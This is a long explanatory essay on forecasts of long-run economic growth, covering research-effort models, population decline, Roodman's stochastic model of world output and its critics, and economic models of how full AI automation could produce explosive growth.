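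The idea production function shows what these findings imply. In it, technology A grows at the rate

g = R^λ / A^(1−φ)

where R is research effort.

Suppose research effort grows at a constant rate n. The top of the fraction then grows at λn, and the bottom at (1 − φ)g. The growth rate g can stay constant only if the two are equal, which means

g = λn / (1 − φ)

This holds when φ is below one. If technology is growing faster than the rate in the formula, the bottom of the fraction grows faster than the top and progress slows. The reverse happens if technology is growing more slowly, so growth settles at that rate. A one-off increase in the number of researchers raises growth for a while, but only continuing increases can raise it permanently.

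If φ is −2.1, the American estimate, and λ is one, research effort growing at about 4.3% a year produces steady growth of 4.3 / 3.1, or 1.4% a year, which is not far from the actual record. If research effort grew by only 0.5% a year, steady growth would be 0.16% a year.

So a century of steady growth may have depended on a research workforce that grew several times as fast as the population. This would explain why American income per person kept rising at about the same rate while population growth fell by three-quarters. John Fernald and Charles Jones, in *The Future of US Economic Growth* (2014), attribute more than three-quarters of growth since 1950 to rising education and a rising share of people doing research. Neither can rise indefinitely. The share of people doing research, for example, cannot exceed 100%. But that share could still rise for decades, because China, India and other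 countries have many potential researchers to train.

The formula's weak point is φ. Economists infer its value from the same slowdown they use it to explain, and that value may change. A new tool that makes research easier would look like a rise in φ or R, which economists could not predict from past data.

### Charles Jones on a shrinking population

If the share of people who do research is constant in the long run, a shrinking population will have fewer researchers every year. Most growth models assume a constant or rising population. In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), Jones instead assumed that it falls for ever at a constant rate, and found that living standards stop rising.

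The reason is simplest to see by adding up all the research that people will ever do. If research effort falls by 1% a year, the total from now to eternity equals only 100 years of research at today's level. A finite amount of research produces a finite improvement in technology. If η is the rate of decline, g₀ is today's growth rate of technology and λ equals one, technology eventually reaches

(1 + (1 − φ) × g₀ / η)^(1/(1−φ))

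times its present level. The table applies this formula to technology that now grows by 1.5% a year.

| φ | Final level of technology if population falls 0.5% a year | Final level if population falls 1% a year | Growth after a century, at 1% decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.1 | 2.1 times today's | 1.7 times | 0.14% a year |
| 0.5 | 6.3 times | 3.1 times | 0.37% a year |
| 1 | 20 times | 4.5 times | 0.55% a year |

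The bottom row uses the limit of the formula as φ approaches one, the optimistic case in which a constant number of researchers can sustain constant growth for ever. Even then, growth dies out if the number of researchers keeps shrinking, so how hard ideas are to find affects the height of the ceiling but not whether there is one.

Jones called this outcome, in which population dwindles and living standards stagnate, the Empty Planet. If population grows, the same equations give the Expanding Cosmos, in which population and incomes increase without limit. Population eventually shrinks if women have an average of two children and grows if they have two and a half, so a small difference in family size separates the two outcomes. Jones also considered a society that recognises the value of extra people and ideas and encourages larger families. Such a society can avoid stagnation, but if it waits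 too long to act, even its best policy may lead to the Empty Planet.

World population is still growing. In 2024 the United Nations projected that it will peak in the mid-2080s and then fall only slightly, to 10.2 billion by 2100. If that projection holds, the Empty Planet scenario is a concern for the twenty-second century.

The decline may come sooner. The economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde thinks that statistical agencies have overestimated births in nearly all developing countries and assume a rebound in fertility with little justification. He expects population to peak in about 30 years, Asia Times reports. In a 2026 paper, he and Patrick Norrick write that the world is probably already having too few children to keep its population constant in the long run. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Is progress possible in an empty world?*, quotes them as saying that this "has never happened before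 in our history as a species". Population can still rise for decades after fertility falls below the replacement level, because there are so many young adults.

Jones's result depends on population declining indefinitely. At 1.5 children per woman, population would shrink by roughly 1% a year, but nobody knows whether fertility will stay that low for centuries. If groups with large families grew to make up most of the population, as Hanson expects, research could resume after a long gap.

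### Thomas Philippon and additive growth

Thomas Philippon, an economist at New York University, offers a simpler reason to expect slower growth. In *Additive Growth* (2022), he argues that total factor productivity rises by a constant amount each year, not by a constant percentage, and that new ideas add to existing knowledge without multiplying it.

Suppose productivity starts at 100 and rises by two points a year. Growth is 2% at first. After 50 years productivity has reached 200 and growth is 1%. After 150 years productivity has reached 400 and growth is 0.5%, a quarter of its initial rate, even though innovation still adds two points a year.

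Living standards grow somewhat faster than productivity, because firms invest in more capital as productivity rises. If capital receives a third of income, output per worker rises in proportion to productivity to the power of 1.5. Output per worker therefore increases by a larger amount each year, but its percentage growth still falls towards zero.

Philippon tested the idea on American data since the Second World War and on 23 countries since 1890. A straight line fitted the level of productivity better than an exponential curve did, and it also forecast better. When he fitted both models to the early postwar decades and extended them, the exponential curve ended up well above actual productivity, while the straight line stayed close. On this view, economists should have expected the slowdown since the 1970s that so many of them have tried to explain.

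The postwar data are a weak test of whether productivity grows linearly or exponentially. American total factor productivity has only a little more than doubled since the late 1940s, and an exponential curve that doubles once stays within about 6% of the straight line between its end points. A slowdown in exponential growth, for any reason, would also make the straight line fit better.

If productivity now grows by 1% a year along a straight line, extending the line backwards gives zero productivity a hundred years ago, so the yearly gains must have been smaller in the past. Philippon allows for this with occasional breaks at which the line becomes steeper, including one in the United States in the early 1930s, which he links to major technologies such as electricity. But a series of ever steeper lines can look much like an exponential curve, or even one whose growth rate rises. A forecast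 of slowing growth therefore depends on no further break occurring, and the model gives no way to predict one.

The idea production function also produces additive growth if φ is zero and research effort is constant, since technology then rises by the same amount every year. But American research effort has increased 23-fold. If that increase was needed to keep the yearly gains from shrinking, they would shrink once effort stopped growing, and Philippon's forecast would be too optimistic.

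### Whether research needs people

The forecasts based on research effort all assume that only people can do research. Jones's model makes this assumption explicit, since research effort falls in step with population. In its summary of the model, Asia Times says that the supply of new ideas will dwindle "unless AI manages to fully replace" human scientists and engineers.

In 2018 Gordon played down the effect of robots and artificial intelligence, describing it as evolutionary because they were replacing workers slowly and in only a minority of industries. That was a fair description of the time, but it is weak evidence about machines that can do research themselves, which hardly existed then.

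The steady-growth formula can be used to estimate how much machines would have to contribute. If φ is at the pessimistic value of −2.1, λ is one, and population falls by 1% a year, total research effort would have to grow by 1.5 × 3.1, or about 4.7% a year, to keep technology growing by 1.5% a year. Effort per person would have to grow by about 5.7% a year, doubling every 12 or 13 years. People cannot keep that up by moving into research from other jobs. Machines might, if they can take over whole research projects and the number of machines grows as fast as their cost falls.

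If machines can only assist, the outcome depends on how much of the work still needs a person. A chemist whose software plans experiments in seconds may still wait weeks for the results. In that case, more computing power does little to raise R, and a shrinking supply of scientists would still hold back growth.

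## David Roodman's model of twelve thousand years of output

Forecasts of slower growth mostly rest on a century or two of data from rich countries. David Roodman accepts that this evidence points to world growth of 2.5% a year or less, but he wanted to compare it with a much longer record. In a paper dated June 2020 and posted to a preprint archive in May 2026, he worked out what a forecaster would expect from the history of world output alone.

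Roodman calls the record of similar cases an outside view. He took the idea from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that forecasts improve when people combine this record with the details of the case. He meant his model to challenge the usual forecast of modest growth, not to replace it.

### History as one draw from a random process

The 1960 population forecast came from fitting a smooth curve to data. This method treats each gap between the curve and the data as a separate error with no effect on later years, but real shocks do affect later years. If a plague kills a third of the workforce, the survivors produce less and have less to invest. If larger economies also grow faster, the plague may delay an industrial revolution by centuries.

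Kremer's regressions avoided part of this problem by explaining growth in each period from the population at its start. But they added a single random error to each period's growth, whether the period lasted a decade or several thousand years, so they left out the effect of an early shock on growth in the rest of the period. This matters for data as unevenly spaced as Roodman's, in which the first two figures are 5,000 years apart and the last two are nine years apart.

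Roodman instead used stochastic calculus, the mathematics of quantities subject to random shocks at every instant, which economists also use to price stock options. In this approach, recorded history is one of many paths that could have happened under the same rules. On another path, someone invents the wheel a thousand years earlier and output takes off sooner. Roodman had to estimate the rules from the one path on record.

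### Building the model

The model starts from the simplest equation for superexponential growth:

growth rate = s × Y^B

Y is GWP and s sets the overall speed. B measures how strongly the growth rate depends on the size of the economy. Doubling output multiplies the growth rate by 2^B. Roodman's main estimate of B is 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46% and the next doubling takes about two-thirds as long as the last.

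Roodman then adds a constant drift, δ, and a random shock:

growth rate = s × Y^B + δ + shock

A negative δ means that knowledge, skills and equipment wear out or get lost at a steady rate. This loss matters most when the economy is small, because s × Y^B is then small too. An economy below a certain size therefore tends to shrink. The shocks average zero, and each is independent of the ones before.

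The typical size of a year's shock is σ × Y^(B/2), where σ is another constant. Roodman chose this form because it lets him calculate the probability of any future level of output exactly, but it also ties the amount of randomness to B. With his estimates, the standard deviation of a year's shock is about half a percentage point in 10,000 BCE and ten points in 2019. Actual growth has been much steadier, staying between −0.7% and 7.3% in every year after 1950 in his own data. Slow growth in recent decades is therefore less unusual under his model than it would be under one with realistic randomness.

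Roodman estimated the four constants by finding the values that make the recorded series most probable. He gave the oldest figures about a third the weight of modern ones because they are so uncertain.

### An explosion in about 2047

Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. When the model starts from output in 2019, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way. The date depends on which data he includes.

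| Data | B | Median explosion year |
|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 BCE, about one figure a decade after 1950 | 0.55 | 2047 |
| From 10,000 BCE, every year after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| From 1 million BCE, about one figure a decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From 1 million BCE, every year after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |

He mildly prefers the first row, because annual figures include short-lived booms and recessions that can make B look too low, and because he thinks the economy may have worked differently before language, when new techniques could not spread through speech. When he included the three figures from before 10,000 BCE and every year after 1950, the modeled chance of early humans ever reaching an economic takeoff was only about 2%.

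The model also gives a probability of about 10^−69 that no explosion ever happens. That figure assumes that the equation is exactly right, and the equation has no path on which growth levels off, so it is not a sensible estimate for the real world. In the model, an explosion is avoided only if a run of bad shocks shrinks the economy until decay outweighs growth. With the preferred estimates, that happens when output falls to about $69 million a year, roughly a millionth of the 2019 figure.

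The year 2047 is much less certain than the confidence range suggests. Without drift or shocks, the number of years until output becomes infinite is 1/(B × g), where g is the current growth rate. Roodman's estimates imply the economy should have been growing by about 7% a year in 2019, which leaves about 25 years, and the shocks raise the median to 28. But output grew by only 3.6% a year in the 2010s. At that rate, with the same B, output would become infinite in about 2071. Growth was 3.5% in 2025, so the same calculation now gives about 2078.

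In Roodman's own tests, extending the end of the data series from 2000 to 2019 had already moved the median explosion year from 2031 to 2047.

He also fitted the model to other series, although he considers it less suitable for them. The median explosion year is 2175 for world population, 2065 for French output per person and 2028 for world output per person. For both measures of output per person, the typical simulation starting in 10,000 BCE explodes before 6600 BCE.

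### How well the model predicts each period

Recorded output stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 simulated histories. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Roodman had fitted the model to the same data and the simulated histories vary enormously. In one set of 20, one path exploded by 3000 BCE while others still had not by 5000 CE.

In a harder test, Roodman fitted the model only to figures before a given date, then simulated many paths from there to the next date. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the paths that started in 1700. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though the data behind those forecasts already included some of the industrial surge. The four percentiles from 1990 onwards were all low.

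If the model were right, the results would be scattered evenly between 0 and 100, in no particular order. Instead, the high ones cluster in the industrial revolution and the low ones at the end. A test on the preferred fit rejects the assumption that successive results are independent (p = 0.007).

The next table shows the same pattern in growth rates. The second column gives s × Y^B at the start of each period, using the estimates from the full series.

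| Period | Growth per year implied by the model | Measured growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1000 | 0.16% | 0.04% |
| 1500–1700 | 0.33% | 0.19% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.40% | 0.52% |
| 1820–1870 | 0.57% | 0.84% |
| 1870–1913 | 0.71% | 2.1% |
| 1950–1960 | 1.7% | 4.7% |
| 1970–1980 | 2.9% | 3.8% |
| 1990–2000 | 4.2% | 3.1% |
| 2010–2019 | 6.2% | 3.6% |

From 1870 to 1913, and again in the 1950s, the economy grew about three times as fast as the equation implies for its size. Since the 1950s the implied rate has more than tripled, while measured growth has fallen. The model matches the average acceleration by smoothing over a sudden rise and a long plateau in the growth rate.

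The gap has widened since 2019. On the model's central path, output rises by about 54% between 2019 and 2025, whereas IMF growth rates imply a rise of about a fifth. Because the model allows for large shocks, slightly less than a fifth of its paths would be at or below the actual figure, so six years of ordinary growth are only weak evidence against it. A stronger test will come by 2037, when Roodman's trend line reaches $500 trillion in 1990 dollars. Output would now have to grow by an average of almost 16% a year to get there.

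### Why Roodman does not expect infinity

Roodman follows the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who regard a singularity in a model as a sign that something the model leaves out is about to become important. He therefore does not forecast infinite output in 2047 or at any other time.

The equation assumes that each tiny improvement spreads around the world instantly and immediately helps produce the next. That may be close enough when growth is 1% a year, but not when it is 1% an hour. Delays would keep output finite, though Roodman thinks artificial intelligence could still make it enormous. The model also assumes that people never change how much they invest or consume, however strange their circumstances become.

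Natural resources are a more serious omission. Roodman studied them in a simulated economy with several inputs, using illustrative numbers. When he held resources fixed and gave them a weight of 0.1 in production, growth still exploded, because better technology more than made up for the fixed input.

He then let resources renew by 0.1% a year while production used them up. The slow renewal made growth take off about a thousand years earlier. But the takeoff soon consumed resources much faster than they could recover, and output collapsed to almost nothing.

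Roodman hopes this scenario is unrealistic, partly because people would probably respond before the collapse. Still, the simulation shows that a model can fit accelerating growth without predicting infinite output. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than the past two centuries suggest, and could grow explosively or collapse. Even a forecaster who gives his model very little weight should therefore give extreme outcomes more weight than they get in the usual forecasts.

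### Ben Garfinkel's critique of the ancient data

Three months after Roodman's paper, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel published *Does economic history point toward a singularity*. He had written most of it before seeing Roodman's work. He argued mainly against Kremer's claim that growth rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century, for which he found very little evidence.

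His first objection is that the early figures are largely guesses. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE all come from "a single speculative paragraph" in Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 atlas of world population, which is also Roodman's source for population up to 1400. McEvedy and Jones themselves joked that they did not often pull their numbers out of the sky.

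In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, the economic historian Timothy Guinnane calls the atlas's figures before 1500 "little more than guesses" for most countries. A world total can be more accurate than the national figures behind it if their errors cancel out. But McEvedy and Jones often inferred a country's population from their view of its economy, so a mistaken view of how ancient economies grew could bias the estimates for many countries in the same direction. Using such figures to test a theory of economic growth is also partly circular.

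Roodman tested the effect of errors in the old data. Lowering all the early figures, by as much as 63% for the oldest, moved the explosion date to 2050, and raising them by up to 170% moved it to 2043. But each test moved every figure in the same direction, and the case for acceleration within the farming era depends heavily on the figure for the year 1, which has an estimated margin of error of 75%.

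| Output in the year 1 | Growth per year, 10,000 BCE to year 1 | Growth per year, year 1 to 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| As estimated | 0.039% | 0.083% |
| 75% higher | 0.045% | 0.046% |

Based on the published figure, growth more than doubled after the year 1. If the true figure was 75% higher, growth hardly changed in more than eleven thousand years. An error of this kind is much too small to explain the later acceleration.

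Garfinkel fitted an equation like Roodman's to population figures up to 1700 and got a range for B of about −0.2 to 0.5. The range includes zero, so growth before the industrial revolution may have been exponential, but it also includes values that would lead to a singularity. He put little weight on the result because the data are so poor.

Garfinkel also looked at archaeological studies that use the number of radiocarbon-dated finds from each period as a rough measure of population. Several show a burst of growth in one region at about the time intensive farming began there. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who commented on a draft, doubted that such counts can track growth when people are also changing how they live and what they leave behind. Garfinkel thought there was about a one in three chance that the counts are almost useless for settling the question.

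### Separate jumps or steady acceleration

Garfinkel's second objection was that a single large change around the industrial revolution explains the record at least as well as continuous acceleration. Foragers could not accumulate much capital because they had to carry it. Farmers grew richer by clearing land and improving crops and animals. Industrial economies have fossil fuels, organised research and mass education. He found it hard to believe that one equation with a few fixed constants could describe all three kinds of economy.

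Christiano replied that a model with several growth rates has more constants to adjust, so it should fit much better before anyone prefers it. He also thought such a model fits the period since 1500 very badly, because growth rose gradually over several centuries. Garfinkel answered that a change from one kind of economy to another could easily take centuries and look untidy. New crops such as maize and potatoes had also reached the Old World from the Americas after 1500, and probably caused much of its population growth.

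Christiano and Garfinkel disagree partly about what to assume when the data are inconclusive. Christiano starts from the simpler equation, and Garfinkel starts from the accounts of economic historians, who usually describe the industrial revolution as a break. Roodman's tests give Garfinkel some support, since they produced three results in a row above the 90th percentile, as a break would. Roodman accepted that growth may speed up in episodes, and even that all such episodes may be over.

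Roodman had two replies to Garfinkel. The first was that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals one, as in Kremer's theory, even though any B above zero eventually leads to a singularity. Garfinkel agreed that whether B is above zero was the more important question.

The second was an objection he also made to Hanson's models, that nobody can judge which curve fits best without a stated model of the errors. Roodman pointed out that if the errors can be anything, even the Manhattan skyline fits world history, because any gap between the curve and the data can be counted as error. Garfinkel accepted this too. Roodman's model states how its errors behave, which makes it easier to criticise than its rivals, and much of the best evidence against it comes from his own paper.

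His point about B is correct but less useful for forecasting than it sounds, because the size of B determines whether a singularity matters this century. The table below starts from growth of 3.5% a year and leaves out drift and shocks.

| B | Years until growth reaches 30% a year | Years until output is infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 29 |
| 0.55 | 46 | 53 |
| 0.2 | 126 | 145 |
| 0 | never | never |

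All four values of B are compatible with faster growth today than in ancient times, if the economy also went through a one-off change. Choosing among them requires good measurements of growth within each era, but these exist only for recent times, when growth has not accelerated.

Rejecting the smooth curve would not make another acceleration unlikely. Garfinkel noted that growth has already jumped twice, and that a forecaster with no other information should probably put the chance of at least one more jump above 50%. That estimate doesn't specify when the jump would happen, and real forecasters do have other information. Cold Takes similarly holds that if Hanson's growth modes described history better than continuous acceleration does, the case for explosive growth this century would be somewhat weaker but would survive.

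### Why theory explains acceleration more easily

Roodman's best argument, that reinvestment tends to speed up growth, depends less on ancient data. In an example from his plain-language account, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. In the first generation, it invests enough to add one unit to each input. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to four units.

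In the next generation the economy has four times as much to invest, so it adds four units to each input. Each rises from 2 to 6, and output rises to 6 × 6, or 36. A generation later, each input rises by 36 to 42, and output reaches 42 × 42, or 1,764. Output has grown 4-fold, then 9-fold, then 49-fold.

The standard growth model, which Robert Solow and Trevor Swan developed separately in the 1950s, avoids this by fixing the growth rates of labour and technology. That simplification is reasonable for explaining several decades of stable growth but implausible over thousands of years, because richer societies can support more people and more research.

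Growth can keep accelerating even as research gets harder. Roodman measures research effort by spending, and by that measure the American data that Bloom and colleagues used imply a φ of about −3. In his example economy, where output feeds back into every input except natural resources, growth can explode for any φ above −9.

That result depends on higher output leading to more people, which it stopped doing as fertility fell. If population grows at a fixed rate and the other values stay the same, growth in Roodman's model explodes only if φ is above about −1.6. At −3, growth settles at a steady rate that depends on how fast the population grows. The same theory can thus produce accelerating growth while output adds people and steady growth afterward.

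## The argument that machines replacing labour would bring explosive growth

In Roodman's theory, growth stops accelerating once extra output no longer leads to extra people. Machines that could do every job would restore the link between output and labour, because an economy can use its output to build more of them. Growth would then depend on how quickly machines can produce more machines and on how much technology improves.

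### Why labour limits growth today

Growth theorists call an input accumulable if higher output leads to more of it. Capital is accumulable because people can invest part of what they produce in buildings and equipment. Labour stopped being accumulable when richer people began having fewer children.

Each year the capital stock gains whatever people save and loses whatever wears out, so

growth of capital = s × Y/K − δ

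Here s is the share of output that people save and invest, Y/K is yearly output per unit of capital, and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. Suppose people save 25% of output, each dollar of capital produces 33 cents of output a year, and 5% of capital wears out. Capital then grows by 25% × 0.33 − 5%, or about 3% a year.

Investment alone cannot keep this up while the number of workers and the level of technology stay the same. In a Cobb–Douglas economy with α at 0.3, doubling the capital raises output by only 23%, because the same people now have twice as many machines to run. Each dollar of capital then produces 20 cents. Saving 25% of that provides 5 cents, just enough to replace the 5% of capital that wears out, so the capital stock stops growing.

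If machines do all the work, doubling the number of machines also doubles the workforce. Output doubles too, each dollar of capital still produces 33 cents, and growth of 3% can continue without new technology. Economists call this the AK model, after its equation Y = A × K, in which A is output per unit of capital.

Replacing every worker therefore removes a limit on growth, but growth of 3% is no faster than today's. Explosive growth also requires people to save more or machines to produce more relative to their cost.

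| Share of output saved | Yearly output per dollar of capital | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $0.33 | 3% | 22 years |
| 50% | $0.33 | 12% | 6 years |
| 25% | $1 | 20% | 4 years |
| 50% | $1 | 45% | 2 years |

Both changes are plausible. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder (2026) points out that people now consume about four-fifths of output partly because extra factories would have nobody to staff them. Machine workers would remove that reason. An economy could also build fewer houses and offices and more factories, which would raise output per dollar of capital.

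### When growth keeps accelerating

If A is constant, growth may be fast but stays exponential. If machines also get better at making machines, A rises and growth becomes superexponential. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) gives the example of robots that double their numbers in one year and triple them in the next.

Better technology is the usual reason for A to rise. A larger economy can do more research, and because ideas are nonrival, every copy of a factory can use the improved designs.

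Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, worked out how strong this effect has to be. Let output be A × K^β, where β is one if doubling the machines doubles output and lower if something else becomes scarce. In the idea production function, a lasting 1% rise in research effort eventually raises technology by λ/(1 − φ) per cent. Growth accelerates if

β + λ/(1 − φ) > 1

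Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the United States, φ = −2.1 with λ = 1, makes the second term 1/3.1, or 0.32. Growth then accelerates for any β above 0.68, even though ideas are getting much harder to find.

But growth would accelerate only gradually. With β at one and the second term at 0.32, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 18%. An economy growing by 3.5% a year would take roughly a century to reach 30% growth, while one growing by 20% would take about seven years. Unless research becomes much more productive, explosive growth this century depends mostly on how quickly machines can reproduce.

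Data could have the same effect as research. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), production generates data, which allow more tasks to be automated. Productivity then rises with a power of output, and output becomes infinite at a finite date even if each extra piece of data is much less useful than the last.

### Trammell and Korinek's review

Trammell and Korinek revised their review in September 2025 and published a version in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026. They find that automating production alone would greatly speed up growth under almost any standard assumptions, while the effects of automating only research are less certain. They do not estimate how likely either kind of automation is.

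As in Nordhaus's model, machines could bring explosive growth without being perfect substitutes for people, provided the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour rises above one. Trammell and Korinek put that elasticity at one or less today.

Full automation could also arrive without cheaper machines, because wages rise as an economy accumulates capital. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, investors start building machine workers once capital per worker exceeds α/(1 − α) times the price of one, which is half the price if α is one-third. American capital per worker is about $420,000, by the figures Erdil and Besiroglu use, so a machine that could do any job would already be worth building at about $850,000. This assumes that the machine lasts as long as other capital and does the work of one person.

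Machines can multiply faster than consumption grows. Suppose machines can produce more machines unaided, but consumer goods and services still need people, in a Cobb–Douglas combination with a capital share of one-third. If the stock of machines grows by 45% a year, consumption grows by only 15%, and workers keep two-thirds of the income from consumer goods. This result depends on an elasticity of substitution between machines and labour of exactly one, but it shows why a forecast for robots or steel can't be used directly as a forecast for GWP.

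### How likely explosive growth is, according to Davidson and to Erdil and Besiroglu

Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Coefficient Giving gives three arguments for taking explosive growth seriously. First, models that attribute the long acceleration in growth before 1900 to a feedback between ideas and population predict that growth will accelerate again if machines take the place of the extra people. Second, models designed for the steady growth since 1900 also predict explosive growth once capital can replace labour. Third, even if neither kind of model is reliable, growth has risen enormously in the past, which is a reason not to rule out another rise.

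Davidson thought there was a more than 30% chance that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time for explosive growth this century, and a more than one in three chance that such AI would then cause it. Multiplied together, these give a more than 10% chance of explosive growth this century. Without such AI, he expected growth to slow as population growth slows.

The first of those estimates now looks low. Binder notes that by August 2026, AI systems were producing original proofs of long-standing open problems, and researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code. The estimate of advanced AI's effect on growth is still untested, because no economy has replaced its workers with machines.

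Davidson also looked at a survey of experts on long-run growth, who were far more sceptical. On average, they forecast that output per person would grow by 2.1% a year to 2100, and all of them saw at least a 90% chance that growth would average less than 5%. But the survey included growth figures only for the twentieth century, and it had no questions about AI or about outcomes the experts considered unlikely.

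Erdil and Besiroglu also calculate what 30% growth would require without any new ideas. They assume that investors can buy machine workers at a fixed price, and ask how low that price must be. They estimate the price from the computing power of the human brain. If that is 10^15 operations a second, a machine worker costs about $15,000 at 2023 hardware prices, and a saving rate of 20% is enough for 30% growth.

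| Cost of one machine worker | Growth per year at a 20% saving rate, before depreciation |
|---|---|
| $1,500 | 150% |
| $15,000 | 30% |
| $150,000 | 6% |

The result is very sensitive to the cost, and estimates of the brain's computing power span several orders of magnitude. The bottom row corresponds to 10^16 operations a second, which is plausible. At that cost, ordinary depreciation would cancel nearly all the growth. The calculation also leaves out the cost of robot bodies. But computing hardware keeps getting cheaper, and people can run as many copies of a trained AI system as they have computers for.

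Their remaining argument is that even a one-off gain from automation could bring rapid growth while it lasted. A tenfold rise in output would mean growth of 30% a year if it took less than nine years, but only 12% if it took twenty. How large the gain could be depends on the tasks that machines cannot do, which the weak-links model covers in detail.

Erdil and Besiroglu then judge nine objections.

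| Objection | Their main reply | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | The restrictions would have to be worldwide and last for decades | Unlikely |
| Land, energy or other fixed inputs run short | People use only a small part of what is available | Unlikely |
| Automation takes many decades | The last tasks to go add the most output | Unlikely |
| AI systems are too unreliable to deploy | A large share of tasks would have to need people | Unlikely |
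| Official statistics miss the growth | Revisions to past GDP figures show little systematic error | Unlikely |
| Research is harder than expected | Machine workers could multiply without new ideas | Very unlikely |
| People prefer things made by people | This probably covers only 5–10% of tasks | Very unlikely |
| Earlier inventions did not speed up growth | None of them could replace labour in general | Very unlikely |
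| The laws of physics set limits | The economy is still very far from them | Very unlikely |

If the five "unlikely" objections each had a 10% chance of being right, the four "very unlikely" ones each had a 3% chance, and all were independent, the chance that at least one is right would be 48%. Erdil and Besiroglu think the objections are correlated, which lowers that chance. They conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all work, and that a probability below 20% would be unreasonably low. Epoch AI's plain-language summary, *Explosive Growth from AI*, puts the odds at perhaps slightly better than even.

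These forecasts are less independent than they might seem from the number of authors. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, published Davidson's report and funded Erdil and Besiroglu's paper, and Binder now works there.

### The GATE simulation

Most of these models compare an economy before automation with one after it. *GATE* (2025), a simulation by Epoch AI, follows the change year by year. In the model, investment pays for chips and for research into better chips and software. The resulting computing power determines which tasks AI can do and how many digital workers are available to do them. Their work raises output, and part of the extra output is reinvested in AI.

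The simulation includes several constraints on growth. Building up capital quickly costs more than doing it slowly, tasks still done by people can hold back the others, and users can add a fixed input such as land. Energy and the heat that computers release are also limited. Users choose how much computing power full automation needs and whether displaced workers find other jobs or leave the workforce. The growth path depends on these choices, so the simulation does not give a single forecast.

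By default, GATE calculates the investment that a planner with perfect foresight would choose to give people the most consumption over time. This planner spends heavily on AI before it pays off, knowing that it will. Real investors don't know this, and they can't capture all the benefits of their research. GATE has optional settings to account for each problem, and both lower investment and delay automation.

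The simulation also leaves out some things that would speed up growth and others that would slow it, including technical progress outside AI, shortages of training data and new kinds of work. It is more useful for finding out which assumptions matter than for predicting when a takeoff would happen.

### How fast industry could copy itself

Recent work on an "industrial explosion", a rapid expansion of automated factories, tries to measure how quickly machines could reproduce, which none of these models does. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a robot running almost all the time works about five times the hours of an employee on a 40-hour week, so it could earn back its cost quickly, and the number of robots could double within months. The paper also cites fruit flies as proof that complex things can copy themselves very fast, and adds that industry has an advantage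 over flies because people can accept short-term losses to build something that grows faster later.

How quickly robots pay for themselves is a poor guide to how fast the whole economy could grow, though. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing labour at $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. But building more robots also requires power stations, mines and steel mills, which take far longer to pay for themselves.

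Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* therefore starts with all of American industry. Government tables from 2017 record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. Binder adds the equipment and buildings each industry needs and how fast they wear out. He then uses a method developed by the mathematician John von Neumann to look for the mix of industries that would grow fastest if it reinvested everything it made.

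In that mix, machinery rises from 1.1% of output to 17%, and construction from 4.7% to nearly 20%. In the simple formula, an economy that saved everything but kept today's average output per dollar of capital would grow by 28% a year (100% × 0.33 − 5%). An economy with Binder's mix would grow about twice as fast.

| Assumptions, each added to those above | Doubling time with equipment used as now | Doubling time with round-the-clock operation |
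|---|---|---|
| Machine labour is free | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computers cost money | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice as much capital | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| New equipment takes a month to come into use, and buildings six | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

The bottom row corresponds to growth of 26% or 38% a year, the first below the usual threshold for explosive growth and the second above it. If robots and computing cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, the doubling time in the second row rises from 1.2 to 2.1 years.

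Today's economy has the wrong mix of industries for such growth, so the start would be slower. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* measures the economy's size by its energy output. If half of output is saved and new capital takes half a year to bring into use, energy output would double 4.3 years after machines become able to do every job, and again 2.3 years later. This is growth of about 17% a year, then 35%.

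The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* allows production methods to change and estimates doubling times of four to eight months. Factories without people need no offices or canteens, and cheap equipment that wears out sooner would suit a fast-growing economy. Some of the best methods are old ones, such as those of a 1947 steel mill, which used more workers but less capital per ton than a modern mill. That is an advantage when labour is nearly free.

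These are the best available figures for how fast machines could reproduce, because they come from real production. But they assume that AI can do every job in every industry with existing equipment, using about as much computation as a human brain. They also measure physical output, which Binder does not convert to GDP because goods that machines make in huge numbers would become very cheap and count for less in the total.

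### Land, energy and materials

Machines need land and energy, and nobody can manufacture land. Trammell and Korinek estimate that less than 5% of income goes to natural resources. If that share stays constant, the economy's steady growth rate equals the growth rate of total factor productivity divided by the share. If productivity grows by 1% a year, the economy can grow by 20% a year with a 5% share, but by only 5% a year with a 20% share.

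The economy may take a long time to reach that steady rate. With saving at 25% and each dollar of capital initially producing 33 cents, growth in this model would take about 80 years to reach even 10%. Scarce land is not much of an obstacle to explosive growth, but a small income share for land does little to cause it unless machines can also make more machines quickly.

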